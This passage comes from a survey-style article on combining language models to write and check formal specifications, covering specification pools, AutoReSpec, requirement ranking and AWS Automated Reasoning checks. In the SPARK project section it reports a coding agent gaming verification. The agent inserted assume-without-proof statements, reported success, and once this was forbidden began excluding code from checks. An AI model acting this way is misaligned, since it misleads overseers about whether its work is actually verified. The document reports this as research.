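Pooling also has limits. Gemini alone produced 46 valid specifications, more than GPT-5 and Claude combined. Adding the other five models raised the total to 59, but for the remaining 105 tasks no model produced a valid specification. The experiment did not give Gemini six attempts at each task, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from using different models rather than from making more attempts.

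One of Claude's failures shows the kind of error a checker has to catch. The task was to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude's specification required every position of the returned string to come no later than every position of a longest string. In the list ["a", "a"], the string "a" appears at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 to be at most 0. The specification is too strong because it rejects the correct answer, but it compiled in Rocq without error.

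### What a failed equivalence proof means

To compare the models with human experts, Yang and colleagues took one valid specification for each of the 59 tasks in the pool, using the best-ranked model's where several had succeeded. Of the experts' 164 specifications, 50 passed the same two checks. The pool had up to six attempts at each task and the experts had one, so its higher total does not mean that the models were better. The best single model had 46 valid specifications, slightly fewer than the experts. The prover's limits probably lowered the experts' score as well.

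Models and experts both had a valid specification for 29 tasks. Gemini then tried to prove, for each of these, that the model's specification implied the expert's and the reverse:

| Result of the attempted proofs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both directions proved (equivalent) | 9 |
| One direction proved | 3 |
| Neither direction proved | 17 |

On 20 of the 29 tasks, the prover may have failed to show full equivalence because the proof was too difficult, not because the models and experts disagreed. An equivalence proof has to cover every possible input, which usually requires induction, and the prover struggled even with individual test cases. The researchers inspected by hand the three tasks where only one direction was proved and found the specifications equivalent. They report no such inspection of the other 17, so there could be anywhere from zero to 17 real differences.

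If the two specifications really differed, someone would still have to compare them with the intent to find out which was right. The expert might have made the mistake, or the task description might allow both readings, for example if it does not mention empty lists. Equivalence does not prove that both are right either, although in these nine cases both specifications had also passed hundreds of tests.

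The practical problem for Specification Consensus is that an ensemble may abstain even when its members agree. If provers complete only about a third of the equivalence proofs between good specifications of short programs, a rule that requires such a proof will reject most of those specifications. The tool for hardware designs had this problem to a lesser degree, because most of its comparisons ended in a definite answer. Newer provers may complete more of the proofs, since the models in this experiment date from late 2025 and AI systems have since improved greatly at formal proof.

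### A second model as a fallback

A pool needs a checker, and a program verifier can do the checking if the program already exists. *AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) uses this approach for Java. One model reads a program and writes a specification, and a verifier checks whether the program satisfies it. If the proof fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. If it keeps failing, a second model takes over and receives only the last failed specification and its error message. The system chooses both models based on the program's structure, such as whether it contains nested loops.

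The second step often uses a different model, which tries to repair what the first could not. The two models never vote or compare specifications. This arrangement produced specifications that passed verification for 119 of 120 programs, compared with 100 for an earlier tool called SpecGen. On a harder set of 72 programs, it succeeded on 67 and SpecGen on 58.

Ayon and Ahmed also tested versions in which the same model played both roles. They ran each version ten times and counted a program as verified if at least one run succeeded. To see whether the specifications were too weak, they checked how many mutants of the program each verified specification rejected:

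| Models used | Attempts allowed | Programs verified, of 120 | Mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone | 10 | 103 | 30% |
| Llama 3, then Llama 3 | 5 + 5 | 105 | 21% |
| GPT-4o, then GPT-4o | 5 + 5 | 94 | 85% |
| Two different models, chosen by program type | 10 + 10 | 119 | 60% |

When Llama 3 handed the task to a fresh copy of itself, the system succeeded on two more programs, but the specifications became weaker and the success rate of individual runs fell from 65% to 23%. Two different models did much better, but they had twice as many attempts, and the system also matched them to the type of program. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from using a different second model.

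The number of verified programs also does not measure specification errors. Llama 3's low mutant scores suggest that many of its specifications passed verification because they were too weak. The models also derived their specifications from the code, so they could copy its mistakes, as models did with C programs in Wang and colleagues' work. AutoReSpec makes it easier to obtain a specification that a program satisfies, but it has no independent description of the program's intended behavior to compare that specification with.

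### Agreement as a way to order human review

Security requirements in ordinary language have no verifier, so people have to judge them. Agreement among the models can help them decide what to read first. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo, 2026) studied requirements that models had derived from ten items in ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for information security. The ensemble repeatedly sampled four models (Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2-72B, Mixtral 8×22B and GPT-4 Turbo), with 24 runs in 12 configurations.

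Experts judged 72 of the generated requirements valid and 111 invalid. A typical configuration found fewer than half of the valid ones. The pool contained all of them by definition, because the experts judged only what the models had written, so any requirement that all 24 runs missed is absent from the count. An analyst using the pool would also have to sort through a long list in which about three in five entries are invalid.

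Perez-Acuna and colleagues then ranked the list by how many runs had produced each requirement. A valid requirement chosen at random ranked above an invalid one about 82% of the time, compared with about 70% for the best single configuration. Giving more weight to runs from more reliable models raised the 82% to 87%. Agreement was therefore evidence of validity, but far from conclusive.

Ranking by agreement avoids the choice between 41 specifications and eight. A rare but valid requirement that a majority vote would delete stays on the list, only further down. Someone still has to read the list, however, and an analyst who stops early will miss the valid requirements that few runs proposed.

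### Defects that survived proof

Human reviewers may also notice errors that a proof cannot reveal. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes supervising coding agents that wrote and verified a large collection of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote most of the specifications themselves. The verifier completed all 49,280 proofs it needed, but some of the software was still wrong.

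In one defect, the agent's program for FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging keys, always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. In another, the agent's program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, swapped two of the inputs used to compute the keys. The specifications were too weak to detect either mistake because they required the programs to avoid crashes, overflows and similar faults, but not to compute what the standards prescribe.

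Testing, rather than human reading, exposed both defects. Official test cases for the larger versions revealed the FrodoKEM error. The SSH error appeared when the program tried to communicate with OpenSSH, a widely used program for the same protocol, and the first encrypted message came out wrong. That test resembled an ensemble of two because it checked the program against an independent one with a long record of use.

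Human review did catch the agent cheating. When the agent could not complete some of the proofs for ML-KEM, it inserted statements that tell the verifier to assume a fact without proof, and then reported success. Philipp forbade this, and the agent began excluding parts of the code from verification instead. Some code has to be excluded for legitimate reasons, so an automatic ban was impractical and a person still has to enforce the rule.

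Philipp also says that human review of specifications resolved some defects, but gives no specific example, and the project had no comparison group without such review. The project is therefore better evidence for combining several kinds of checks than for the skill of human readers. Philipp suggests having independent agents derive programs and tests from the same standard, because an agent that writes both can build the same wrong assumption into both. A second agent might well have noticed the swapped inputs, unless it made the same mistake.

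### Models compared with human reviewers

The few direct comparisons between models and human reviewers concern individual models. In *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Compete with Human Requirements Reviewers?*, Seifert, Jöckel and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment in which computer science students had searched requirements documents for defects, but used GPT-4-Turbo instead of students. The model reported few defects, and these rarely matched the sample solution. Its answers also changed little when the researchers varied the prompt, which suggests that pooling its responses to different prompts would have added little. GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and the researchers had to adapt the materials for it, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

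*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark in which human experts set the answers. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic each assessed engineering requirements 100 times, including some for a robotic device on the International Space Station. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems that experts had identified, with a false-alarm rate of 11%. The models almost always failed to flag incorrect or unnecessary requirements.

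Shefa and colleagues did not combine the runs, but their results bear on ensembles. As with teams of human inspectors, a majority vote would discard any problem that most runs miss, while pooling every run's findings would accumulate false alarms. If false alarms in separate runs were independent, ten pooled runs would wrongly flag about 69% of the sound items (1 − 0.89¹⁰). Runs of one model probably repeat many of the same false alarms, so the figure would be lower, but each extra run would also add less. Neither voting nor pooling helps much with incorrect requirements, the category closest to specification errors, if every model almost always misses them.

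In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether working with ChatGPT helps people inspect requirements. Each of 34 students inspected the requirements for one video game with ChatGPT and those for another without it, looking for warning signs such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers. They scored about 8% higher on average without ChatGPT, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and took about as long either way. Students who started without ChatGPT also improved more between the two sessions, by about 12%, compared with 7% for those who started with it.

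Broccia and colleagues suspect that the students relied too much on the model. The students were novices using models from the first half of 2025, and experienced analysts with current models might benefit. But the result is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer adds an independent opinion. A reviewer who has already seen the model's answer may repeat its mistakes, as two models do when they work from the same faulty list of facts.

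None of these studies compares an ensemble of models with human reviewers. A fair comparison would give both groups the same document and combine each group's findings by the same rule, because the N-fold inspection experiments showed that pooling makes a large difference for people too.

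## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: three models translating each statement

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. The service relies on agreement between models. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works and measures what the agreement adds.

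Before the chatbot is deployed, the service translates the policy document into logic. It later translates each of the chatbot's answers into logic, and a solver compares the answer with the policy. Several models vote on the translation of each answer, but not on the translation of the policy. The translated policy is the specification, so the experiments are evidence about formalizing single statements, not about writing specifications. Other researchers have used votes to select formulas for the security properties of cloud systems, but this service formalizes each policy only once.

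### From a policy document to rules

The service splits the document into passages, and a language model writes variables and logical rules for the statements in each one. If the output is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. The service then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and collects the rules into what An and colleagues call a policy model. This process produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document.

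The running example is a park's admission policy. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the final fee with credits. Credits are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the total expense.

People can vet the rules before anyone relies on them, though this is optional. They can read the rules in logic or in English sentences built from fixed templates, and a solver looks for contradictions. The solver can also generate situations that the rules allow. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a full-time employee with three months' service who qualifies for parental leave. If the real policy requires 12 months, this situation shows a reviewer that the rules are too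 weak.

### How the vote works

Suppose a visitor over 65 asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that it is not. A translation of this exchange has premises P (the visitor is a senior, it is low season, and the budget is $35.40) and a conclusion C (entry is not allowed). Three models each make their own translation using the policy's variables. The service then gives every pair of premises and conclusion a confidence score:

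confidence = (number of translations that entail "if P then C" without ruling out P) / (number of translations)

A translation entails "if P then C" if that statement must be true whenever the translation is, and a solver can check this. The condition about ruling out P is needed because "if P then C" is automatically true when P is false. Without it, a translation that contradicted the premises would count as support for any conclusion.

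If all three models produce the pair above, its confidence is 3/3. If one of them concludes that entry is allowed, there are two pairs, with confidence 2/3 and 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so in the second case the service abstains. It reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows the two readings and a situation in which they differ.

Entailment is a looser test than equivalence because a broad claim supports a narrower one. Suppose two models translate a sentence as "seniors get a discount" and a third translates it as "seniors get a discount in the low season". All three translations support the narrow claim, but only two support the broad one. The default threshold treats this as ambiguous, while a threshold of 2/3 accepts both claims.

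Once the models agree, the solver compares the translation with the policy. Only a "valid" verdict, which means the conclusion must be true, counts as approval. The other verdicts are "invalid" if the conclusion must be false, "satisfiable" if it could be either, and "impossible" if the premises themselves contradict the policy.

In the park example, the visitor can afford entry only by buying 15 credits for $9. Without them, the senior price with fee and tax is (50 × 0.75 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. This is the obvious calculation, and it supports the chatbot's answer. With the credits, the discount falls to 25% and the price before tax rises to $38.125, but the credits cover $15 of that, leaving $23.125 in cash. The visitor then spends (9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34 in total. The solver found this option and returned "satisfiable", because entry depends on whether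 the visitor buys credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, asked to judge the chatbot's answer directly, both accepted it. A single correct translation would have led to the same verdict, so the vote contributed nothing in this case.

### What requiring unanimity changed

An and colleagues measured the effect of the vote on ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents with human-written answers. They altered some of the answers by removing a condition, negating the claim or merging contradictory conditions. The resulting test set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 valid answers and 186 that a checker should not approve. The service used policy models that nobody had vetted and processed each of the 563 examples three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

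The comparison included model judges, which read the policy and the answer and give a verdict without translating either into logic. It also included LINC, an earlier research system that samples several translations from one model and takes a majority vote on the solver's verdicts. Recall is the share of valid answers that a method approves. An and colleagues define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals.

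| Method | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness | Recall | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three judges, all must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Three judges, two must agree | 410 | 35 | 97.9% | 36.3% | 7.9% |
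| One judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 35.4% | 8.0% |
| One judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

Requiring all three translations to agree reduced false approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Requiring only two to agree was almost as strict. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a rule that may explain this. A single claim below the threshold adds an "ambiguous" finding, and the worst finding determines the overall result. If the experiment followed the same rule, one model with a contradictory reading could block approval even when the other two agreed.

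Voting among judges made less difference. Requiring all three to agree removed five of the 35 false approvals that a single judge made, but also 34 correct approvals. Letting one judge think for longer had a much larger effect on recall, without increasing the share of its approvals that were wrong.

LINC had only one false approval, but it failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases. It differs from Amazon's service in too many ways for the comparison to show whether repeated sampling or mixing models works better. An and colleagues do not name the three models that translate the answers, and they did not test three runs of one model, so their experiment measures the benefit of redundancy but not the benefit of using different models.

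### A score that rises with abstention

A method that approves nothing has no false approvals, so its soundness is 100%. Soundness therefore rewards abstention, as An and colleagues acknowledge, so they also report recall. But the two measures together do not show how much of the improvement came from distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

One way to find out is to compare the vote with random rejection. Suppose the service had used one translation and randomly discarded 165 of its 344 approvals, leaving 179, as many as unanimity left. On average, 14 of those would have been wrong, for a soundness of 99.2%, which already exceeds An and colleagues' 99% target. Of the 17 false approvals that unanimity removed, about 13 can therefore be attributed to approving fewer answers, and only about four to picking out wrong answers better than chance would.

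Randomly discarding approvals would also raise the judges' soundness. Keeping a random third of the approvals from the judge with extended thinking would give a soundness of 99.0% and a recall of 18.3%. This would not be a practical way to run a service, but it shows that a soundness above 99% does not require a better checker.

Among approved answers, the share that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three runs of each example were not independent, and the ten false approvals could have come from as few as four examples.

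In an earlier run of the experiment, a larger share of approvals were wrong when translations had to agree. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported this run, which used 522 examples, in the first version of their paper. With one translation, 22 of 354 approvals were wrong (6.2%), compared with 21 of 234 (9.0%) under the two-of-three rule and 13 of 176 (7.4%) under unanimity. Soundness still rose from 98.6% with one translation to 99.2% with unanimity, because the unanimous version approved half as many answers. When the two runs are pooled, 7.0% of approvals were wrong with one translation and 6.5% with unanimity.

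Other measures have the opposite bias. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which studies methods for checking translations from text into logic, includes a baseline that rejects every translation. On one of four benchmarks, this baseline is 77% accurate because most of the translations should be rejected, while a majority vote among three models is 29% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on good items with that on bad ones. By this measure, the baseline scores 50% and the vote 52%. Amazon's service has lower balanced accuracy with unanimity (57%) than with one translation (62%). But balanced accuracy gives missed valid answers as much weight as false approvals, and An and colleagues argue that these errors are far from equally bad in regulated work.

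### Is a false approval worth nine delays?

They argue from the case of a company whose chatbot handles thousands of conversations a day. If the chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, the harm is real and repeated. But if the service fails to approve a correct answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to a human. On this view, the company wants to know how likely any given request is to end in a false approval, which is what soundness measures.

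At the rates in the experiment, 10,000 requests would produce about 160 false approvals with one translation and 59 with unanimity. Requiring unanimity would also hold back about 880 more correct answers, or nearly nine for each false approval avoided, compared with about 12 if approvals were discarded at random. Unanimity is worthwhile if a false approval does more than about nine times as much harm as a delayed correct answer, which is plausible for loans or medical advice. The additional model calls also add expense and delay. The average delay is 5 to 15 seconds, and according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, customers pay for each request even if the result is "ambiguous".

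The argument is weaker for trusting approvals. An and colleagues say that, at 99.4% soundness, a "valid" verdict gives enough assurance to reduce human review. But the risk of skipping review of an approved answer depends on how often approved answers are wrong, which was about one in 18 in this test.

That figure depends on the share of answers that are unfit for approval. In the test it was a third, and a good chatbot should err less often. If 5% of its answers were wrong and the service's error rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong when all three translations had to agree, and 0.9% with one translation. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to catch as the constructed ones, and An and colleagues caution that they may not be.

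AWS's public figures make the distinction even less clear. When the service became generally available in August 2025, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) changed this to up to 99% accuracy "in detecting correct responses". Neither announcement explains how AWS measured accuracy. In An and colleagues' test, the strictest setting detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and 42.4% of its verdicts were right overall.

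In a test on human-vetted policies from six businesses, a model rewrote rejected answers using the service's feedback, and the share of answers approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. The service also judged the revised answers, so some of the increase may come from answers that became better at passing the check without becoming more correct.

A separate experiment on the ConditionalQA documents used outside judges to measure soundness. After up to ten rounds of revision, soundness was 89.9% according to a panel of three model judges and 93.9% according to another automatic method. These judges also make mistakes. On 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable, the panel ended up approving nine answers when its own feedback guided the revisions, while the service ended up approving one.

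### Errors that all three translations share

The vote may have improved the approvals so little because all three translations use variables from the same policy model, and the solver checks them against the same rules. Voting cannot correct errors in those variables or rules, just as it cannot correct errors in a specification that several programs share. An and colleagues do not break down the ten false approvals by cause, so some may come from faulty rules and others from mistakes that all three translators made.

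A missing variable can also lead to a false approval. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for doctor's notes but none for whether they are genuine, the service may find the claim valid. Adding more models would not help, because none of them can express "fake" without a variable for it. The service would probably list that part of the claim as untranslated, but a "valid" verdict covers only the parts that the models translated.

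An and colleagues found errors of this kind when they formalized Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins with a general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The formalization included both the general rule and a rule granting refunds to passengers denied boarding, but did not make the second an exception to the first. This made the specification too strong, so when a chatbot correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could have a refund, the verdict was "impossible".

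Other problems came from the document itself. It offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it, and only the airline can settle that question.

People spent several hours correcting the Ryanair rules, and An and colleagues tested the service before and after on 62 statements and question-answer pairs, using labels assigned by hand:

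| Policy rules | Correct approvals, of 44 | False approvals, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Without vetting | 11 | 2 |
| After vetting | 20 | 0 |

Vetting nearly doubled the correct approvals and removed both false ones, whereas stricter voting reduced both kinds. The test was small and covered one policy, and only about a third of the items were kept out of the vetting process. Although none of the 18 wrong answers was approved, the true rate of false approvals could be as high as 15%. The result still fits how the service works, because correcting a rule can fix both false approvals and missed ones, while a stricter vote can only withhold more approvals.

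### Disagreement as a guide to repairs

Although the models vote only on answers, their disagreements can reveal defects in the policy model. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a policy with two variables for the same thing, tenureMonths and monthsOfService. If one model records two years of service under the first name and another records it under the second, their translations differ even though both interpreted the sentence correctly. Merging the variables solves the problem. Translations can also differ when the customer's words are vague or when a variable's description leaves the unit unclear, so that "5%" becomes 5 in one translation and 0.05 in another.

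The revision experiments suggest looking to the policy for the cause of "ambiguous" results. Within five rounds, rewriting turned 69% of "satisfiable" answers into approved ones, but only 25% of "ambiguous" ones. An and colleagues concluded that changing the policy model was more effective for ambiguous answers. AWS likewise recommends improving variable descriptions first and lowering the confidence threshold only as a last resort.

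Since June 2026, customers have been able to automate some of these repairs. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a workflow that rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations less frequent. But if a new description led every model to record two years of service as 2 when the rules counted in months, the three models would agree on a wrong translation with full confidence.

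## Majority voting on cloud security properties

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks formalize each policy without a vote. In *Safe Autoformalization*, also from AWS, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested voting on specifications, which were rules for configuring cloud systems. When ten runs of one model disagreed about a rule, the largest group of logically equivalent specifications was too weak a quarter of the time. Acar and Goldweber propose choosing a specification by its logical strength instead of its number of votes. Their evidence comes from sampling one model repeatedly, not from combining different models.

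### Choosing among ten formalizations of a maths problem

They compare their own selection rule with two others, which correspond to the two halves of an earlier method for mathematics. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, had one model formalize each problem ten times and then ranked the results. In one problem, the task is to multiply 0.666… by 6. Of four formalizations by GPT-4, two used 2/3 and were correct, while the other two cut the decimal off at 0.66 and 0.6666. A vote works best in cases like this, where the correct versions agree with each other and the wrong ones do not.

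The first half of the method scores each candidate by the size of its equivalence class. The second half has a model translate each candidate back into English and measures how similar the result is to the original text. This can catch errors that a solver misses. For example, a solver may treat the correct formula as equivalent to "4 = 4", which is true but no longer states the original problem.

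| Correct first choice, GPT-4 | GPT-4 ranks its own candidates | Largest equivalence class | Both scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (400 problems) | 37.5% | 42.0% | 45.3% |
| miniF2F (488 problems) | 32.9% | 41.1% | 43.6% |

Voting by equivalence helped all five models that Li and colleagues tested, but it achieved only part of the possible gain. For GPT-4, the share of problems with at least one correct formalization was 20 to 27 percentage points higher with ten attempts than with one. On the 111 hardest MATH problems, voting left accuracy unchanged at 24.3%.

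Some later methods don't use voting. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formalization back into English, formalize that text again and check whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Certifying Faithfulness in LLM Autoformalization* (2026) proposes testing a single formalization by comparing what it implies, and what implies it, with what a reader would expect from the original text.

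### Ordering candidates by strength

Cloud engineers describe the servers, storage and permissions they want in a text file called a template, and AWS sets up the system from it. Before setup, a checker can reject any template that breaks a rule. When a formula expresses a security rule, making it too weak is usually much worse than making it too strong, but a plurality vote, which Acar and Goldweber call "majority vote", treats the two errors the same.

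Their alternative, the entailment graph, works as follows:

1. A model writes ten candidates, and a solver sorts them into equivalence classes.
2. The solver orders the classes by strength. It draws an arrow from one class to another if the second accepts every template that the first accepts, and some others as well. Two classes may also be incomparable, with no arrow between them.
3. The search starts from the strongest classes. For each arrow, the solver works out a formula for the extra cases, meaning those that the weaker class accepts and the stronger one rejects. A model then judges whether all these extra cases satisfy the rule.
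4. If the model says yes, the search moves to the weaker class. If not, it stays where it is. When it can move no further, it returns the formula it has reached, or several if the search has branched.

Suppose that formula u guarantees the intent and that v is weaker. Every template that v accepts is either one that u also accepts, which therefore satisfies the intent, or one of the extra cases, "v and not u". So v guarantees the intent exactly when all the extra cases satisfy it. The third step is therefore enough, and the model only has to judge the difference between two formulas instead of comparing a whole formula with a whole sentence.

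Acar and Goldweber illustrate the search with the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One candidate formula requires a certificate and a signed token, a weaker one requires only the certificate, and a still weaker one accepts any valid credential. If the service handles card payments under a standard that requires proof of authorization for each payment, the search cannot drop the token and stops at the first formula. If the service runs on a trusted internal network, the search can drop the token, then the certificate, and end at "any valid credential". The candidates are the same in both settings, so a vote among them would choose the same formula both times.

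If the model wrongly rejects a step, the search stops early and returns a formula that is stronger than necessary, which may block acceptable templates but still guarantees the intent. If the model wrongly accepts a step, the search moves to a formula that may admit a violation. Acar and Goldweber proved, with proofs checked in Lean, that the search is safe as long as the model never wrongly accepts a step. To make wrong acceptances less likely, they ask the model each question five times and move only if a majority of the answers are yes.

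The proof also requires the search to have a safe starting point, which in theory is a formula that rejects every template. The first question is then whether even the strongest candidates guarantee the intent, but the implementation skips this question and assumes they do.

### Four candidates against three

One of the rules concerns API Gateway, an AWS service that receives web requests and passes them to other programs. All methods in a "stage", which is a deployed version of an interface, must have logging enabled. The model's ten candidates fell into four equivalence classes:

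| Candidates | What the formula requires | Stage with no methods configured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least one configured method, and logging for every configured method | Rejected |
| 4 | Logging for every configured method | Accepted |
| 1 | Something weaker | Accepted |
| 2 | Something weaker still | Accepted |

The class of four accepts a stage with no configured methods because such a stage has no method without logging. But on AWS, a stage with no logging configured violates the rule, so the class of three has the intended meaning. A plurality vote picks the class of four, which is too weak. Every other class is also weaker than the intended one, so seven of the ten candidates were too weak, in three different ways. In the list task that Dai and colleagues gave to Qwen3.6-Flash, the largest class was also too weak because of a special case.

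The graph search started from the class of three. It would have moved to the class of four only if the model had judged that a stage with no configured methods satisfies the rule. The model did not, so the search returned the intended formula.

This does not mean that the model worked out what AWS intended. Acar and Goldweber also search in the opposite direction for the strongest formula that the rule clearly implies. That search stopped at the class of four, because nothing in the text requires any method to exist. The model therefore treated the text as ambiguous, and the graph method returns the stronger reading in such cases. If AWS had meant the weaker reading, the same procedure would have returned a formula that was too strong.

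In this case, the results of the two searches differ by exactly those stages that have no configured methods, so an engineer can see what to ask the people who wrote the rule. The class sizes show only that the candidates disagree.

AWS's own check for this requirement supports the stronger reading. According to AWS's *Amazon API Gateway controls*, a stage fails if its list of method settings is missing or empty. The check also requires an entry that turns on logging for all methods at once. A stage that lists a single method, with logging enabled, would satisfy the formula in the class of three but fail AWS's check. By that standard, even the formula that the study treats as correct is too weak.

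### Results on 20 disputed rules

The main experiment used 64 existing rules for 20 types of AWS resource. For each rule, Claude Opus 4.6 received background from AWS documentation and wrote ten candidate formulas. All ten were equivalent for 44 rules, and the comparison covers the other 20. The researchers deployed templates that should comply and templates that should not, to find out what each rule allows in practice. An expert then judged the selected formulas.

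They compared the plurality vote and the graph with two other ways of choosing. In Universal Self-Consistency, the model sees the rule, the background and all ten candidates in one prompt and picks the most consistent candidate. The other method keeps the model but not the graph. The model judges separately whether each candidate guarantees the rule, and the method chooses the weakest candidate that passes.

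| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strong | Unsafe (too weak) | No candidate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

With only 20 rules, making no unsafe choices is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Universal Self-Consistency made two unsafe choices, and the difference between zero and two could easily be due to chance.

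Avoiding unsafe choices is also easy if strictness is not penalized. Joining all ten candidates with "and" produces a formula at least as strong as any of them, which is safe whenever at least one candidate is. As with the soundness score for Automated Reasoning checks, a second measure is needed, in this case the number of exact matches. The graph matched the expert's formula for 18 rules, compared with 10 for the next best method, a gap too large to attribute to chance. This is better evidence that the graph selects good formulas and not merely strict ones.

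The two searches added a moderate number of model calls. The search that selects the formula needed 54 questions in total for the 20 rules, with each question asked five times, or about 14 extra calls per rule. The second search, which locates the ambiguity, needed about as many again. A plurality vote needs only the ten calls that produce the candidates.

### What the graph adds to the model's judgement

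If the model never made mistakes, it would choose the same formulas with and without the graph. Acar and Goldweber therefore attribute the difference in results to the form of the question. When asked about whole formulas, the model contradicted itself on three of the 20 rules by approving a weaker candidate while rejecting a stronger one that implies it. It also rejected all the candidates for six rules, even though the correct formula was among them.

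But the two versions also treat the strongest candidates differently. The graph search accepts them without asking about them, so it always has something to return, whereas the version without the graph had to approve every candidate. If that version had fallen back on the strongest candidate whenever it rejected them all, it would have made a choice for all six rules. Its five unsafe choices are better evidence that the narrower questions help, because a fallback would not have prevented them.

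As a direct check on the model's answers, a solver also re-examined the 30 steps that the model had accepted, using the expert's formulas as the intent. It confirmed 22 and found one to be wrong. The other seven depended on facts that nobody had formalized, such as which server types use a particular hardware platform. The wrong answer concerned a rule about encryption keys and the permissions of programs that use them. The model considered one program at a time and overlooked a template with two programs, only the second of which broke the rule. This mistake did not affect the final choice, but mistakes of this kind can make the graph unsafe.

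### Three unsafe choices in a larger test

For a larger test, Acar and Goldweber added two altered versions of each rule, which gave 192 statements. The model produced usable candidates for 176 of them, and the candidates disagreed for 152. This time the model received no background information, and a single prompt asked it for ten *distinct* formalizations. That puts a plurality vote at a disadvantage, because the number of similar candidates no longer reflects how often the model would reach a reading on its own. In 33 cases, two or more classes tied for the largest.

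A solver, rather than an expert, judged these results by checking whether each method's choice was at least as strong as the graph's. The plurality vote chose a weaker formula in 36 cases (24%) and Universal Self-Consistency in 34 (22%). These are not error rates, because the graph's choice may have been stronger than necessary. The graph's choice passes this check by definition, and so does the formula made by joining all ten candidates with "and".

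To look for unsafe choices by the graph, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 review them and then inspected by hand the 13 that it flagged. Three were cases in which the model had wrongly accepted a step:

- Two came from one rule and its altered version, which require the encryption setting for a file system to be "ENABLED". The chosen formulas also accepted "enabled" in lower case, because the model reasoned that the rule did not specify the case. AWS recognizes only the upper-case value, so a template could pass the check and leave the data unencrypted in transit.
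- The third came from an altered rule about code written directly into a template, which requires a certain setting and ends with "(Node.js and Python only)". The model took these words to limit where the requirement applies, so the formula accepted templates in other languages, such as Java. In fact, the feature works only with those two languages, and AWS would refuse to deploy such a template.

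Acar and Goldweber call the second reading "textually defensible". They expect that giving the model AWS's lists of permitted values would prevent all three errors, but have not tested this.

In the other ten flagged cases, no candidate was strong enough. The search should have abstained, but the implementation assumes that the strongest candidates are safe, so it returned a formula that was too weak. The researchers count these cases as abstentions and report that the graph was safe in at least 149 of 152 cases (98%). Based on the formulas actually returned, the graph was safe in at most 139 cases (91%).

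The true figure may be lower, since nobody inspected the 139 choices that the reviewing model did not flag. That model had also graded the plurality vote's choices much more leniently than the expert did in the smaller study.

### The 44 rules on which every candidate agreed

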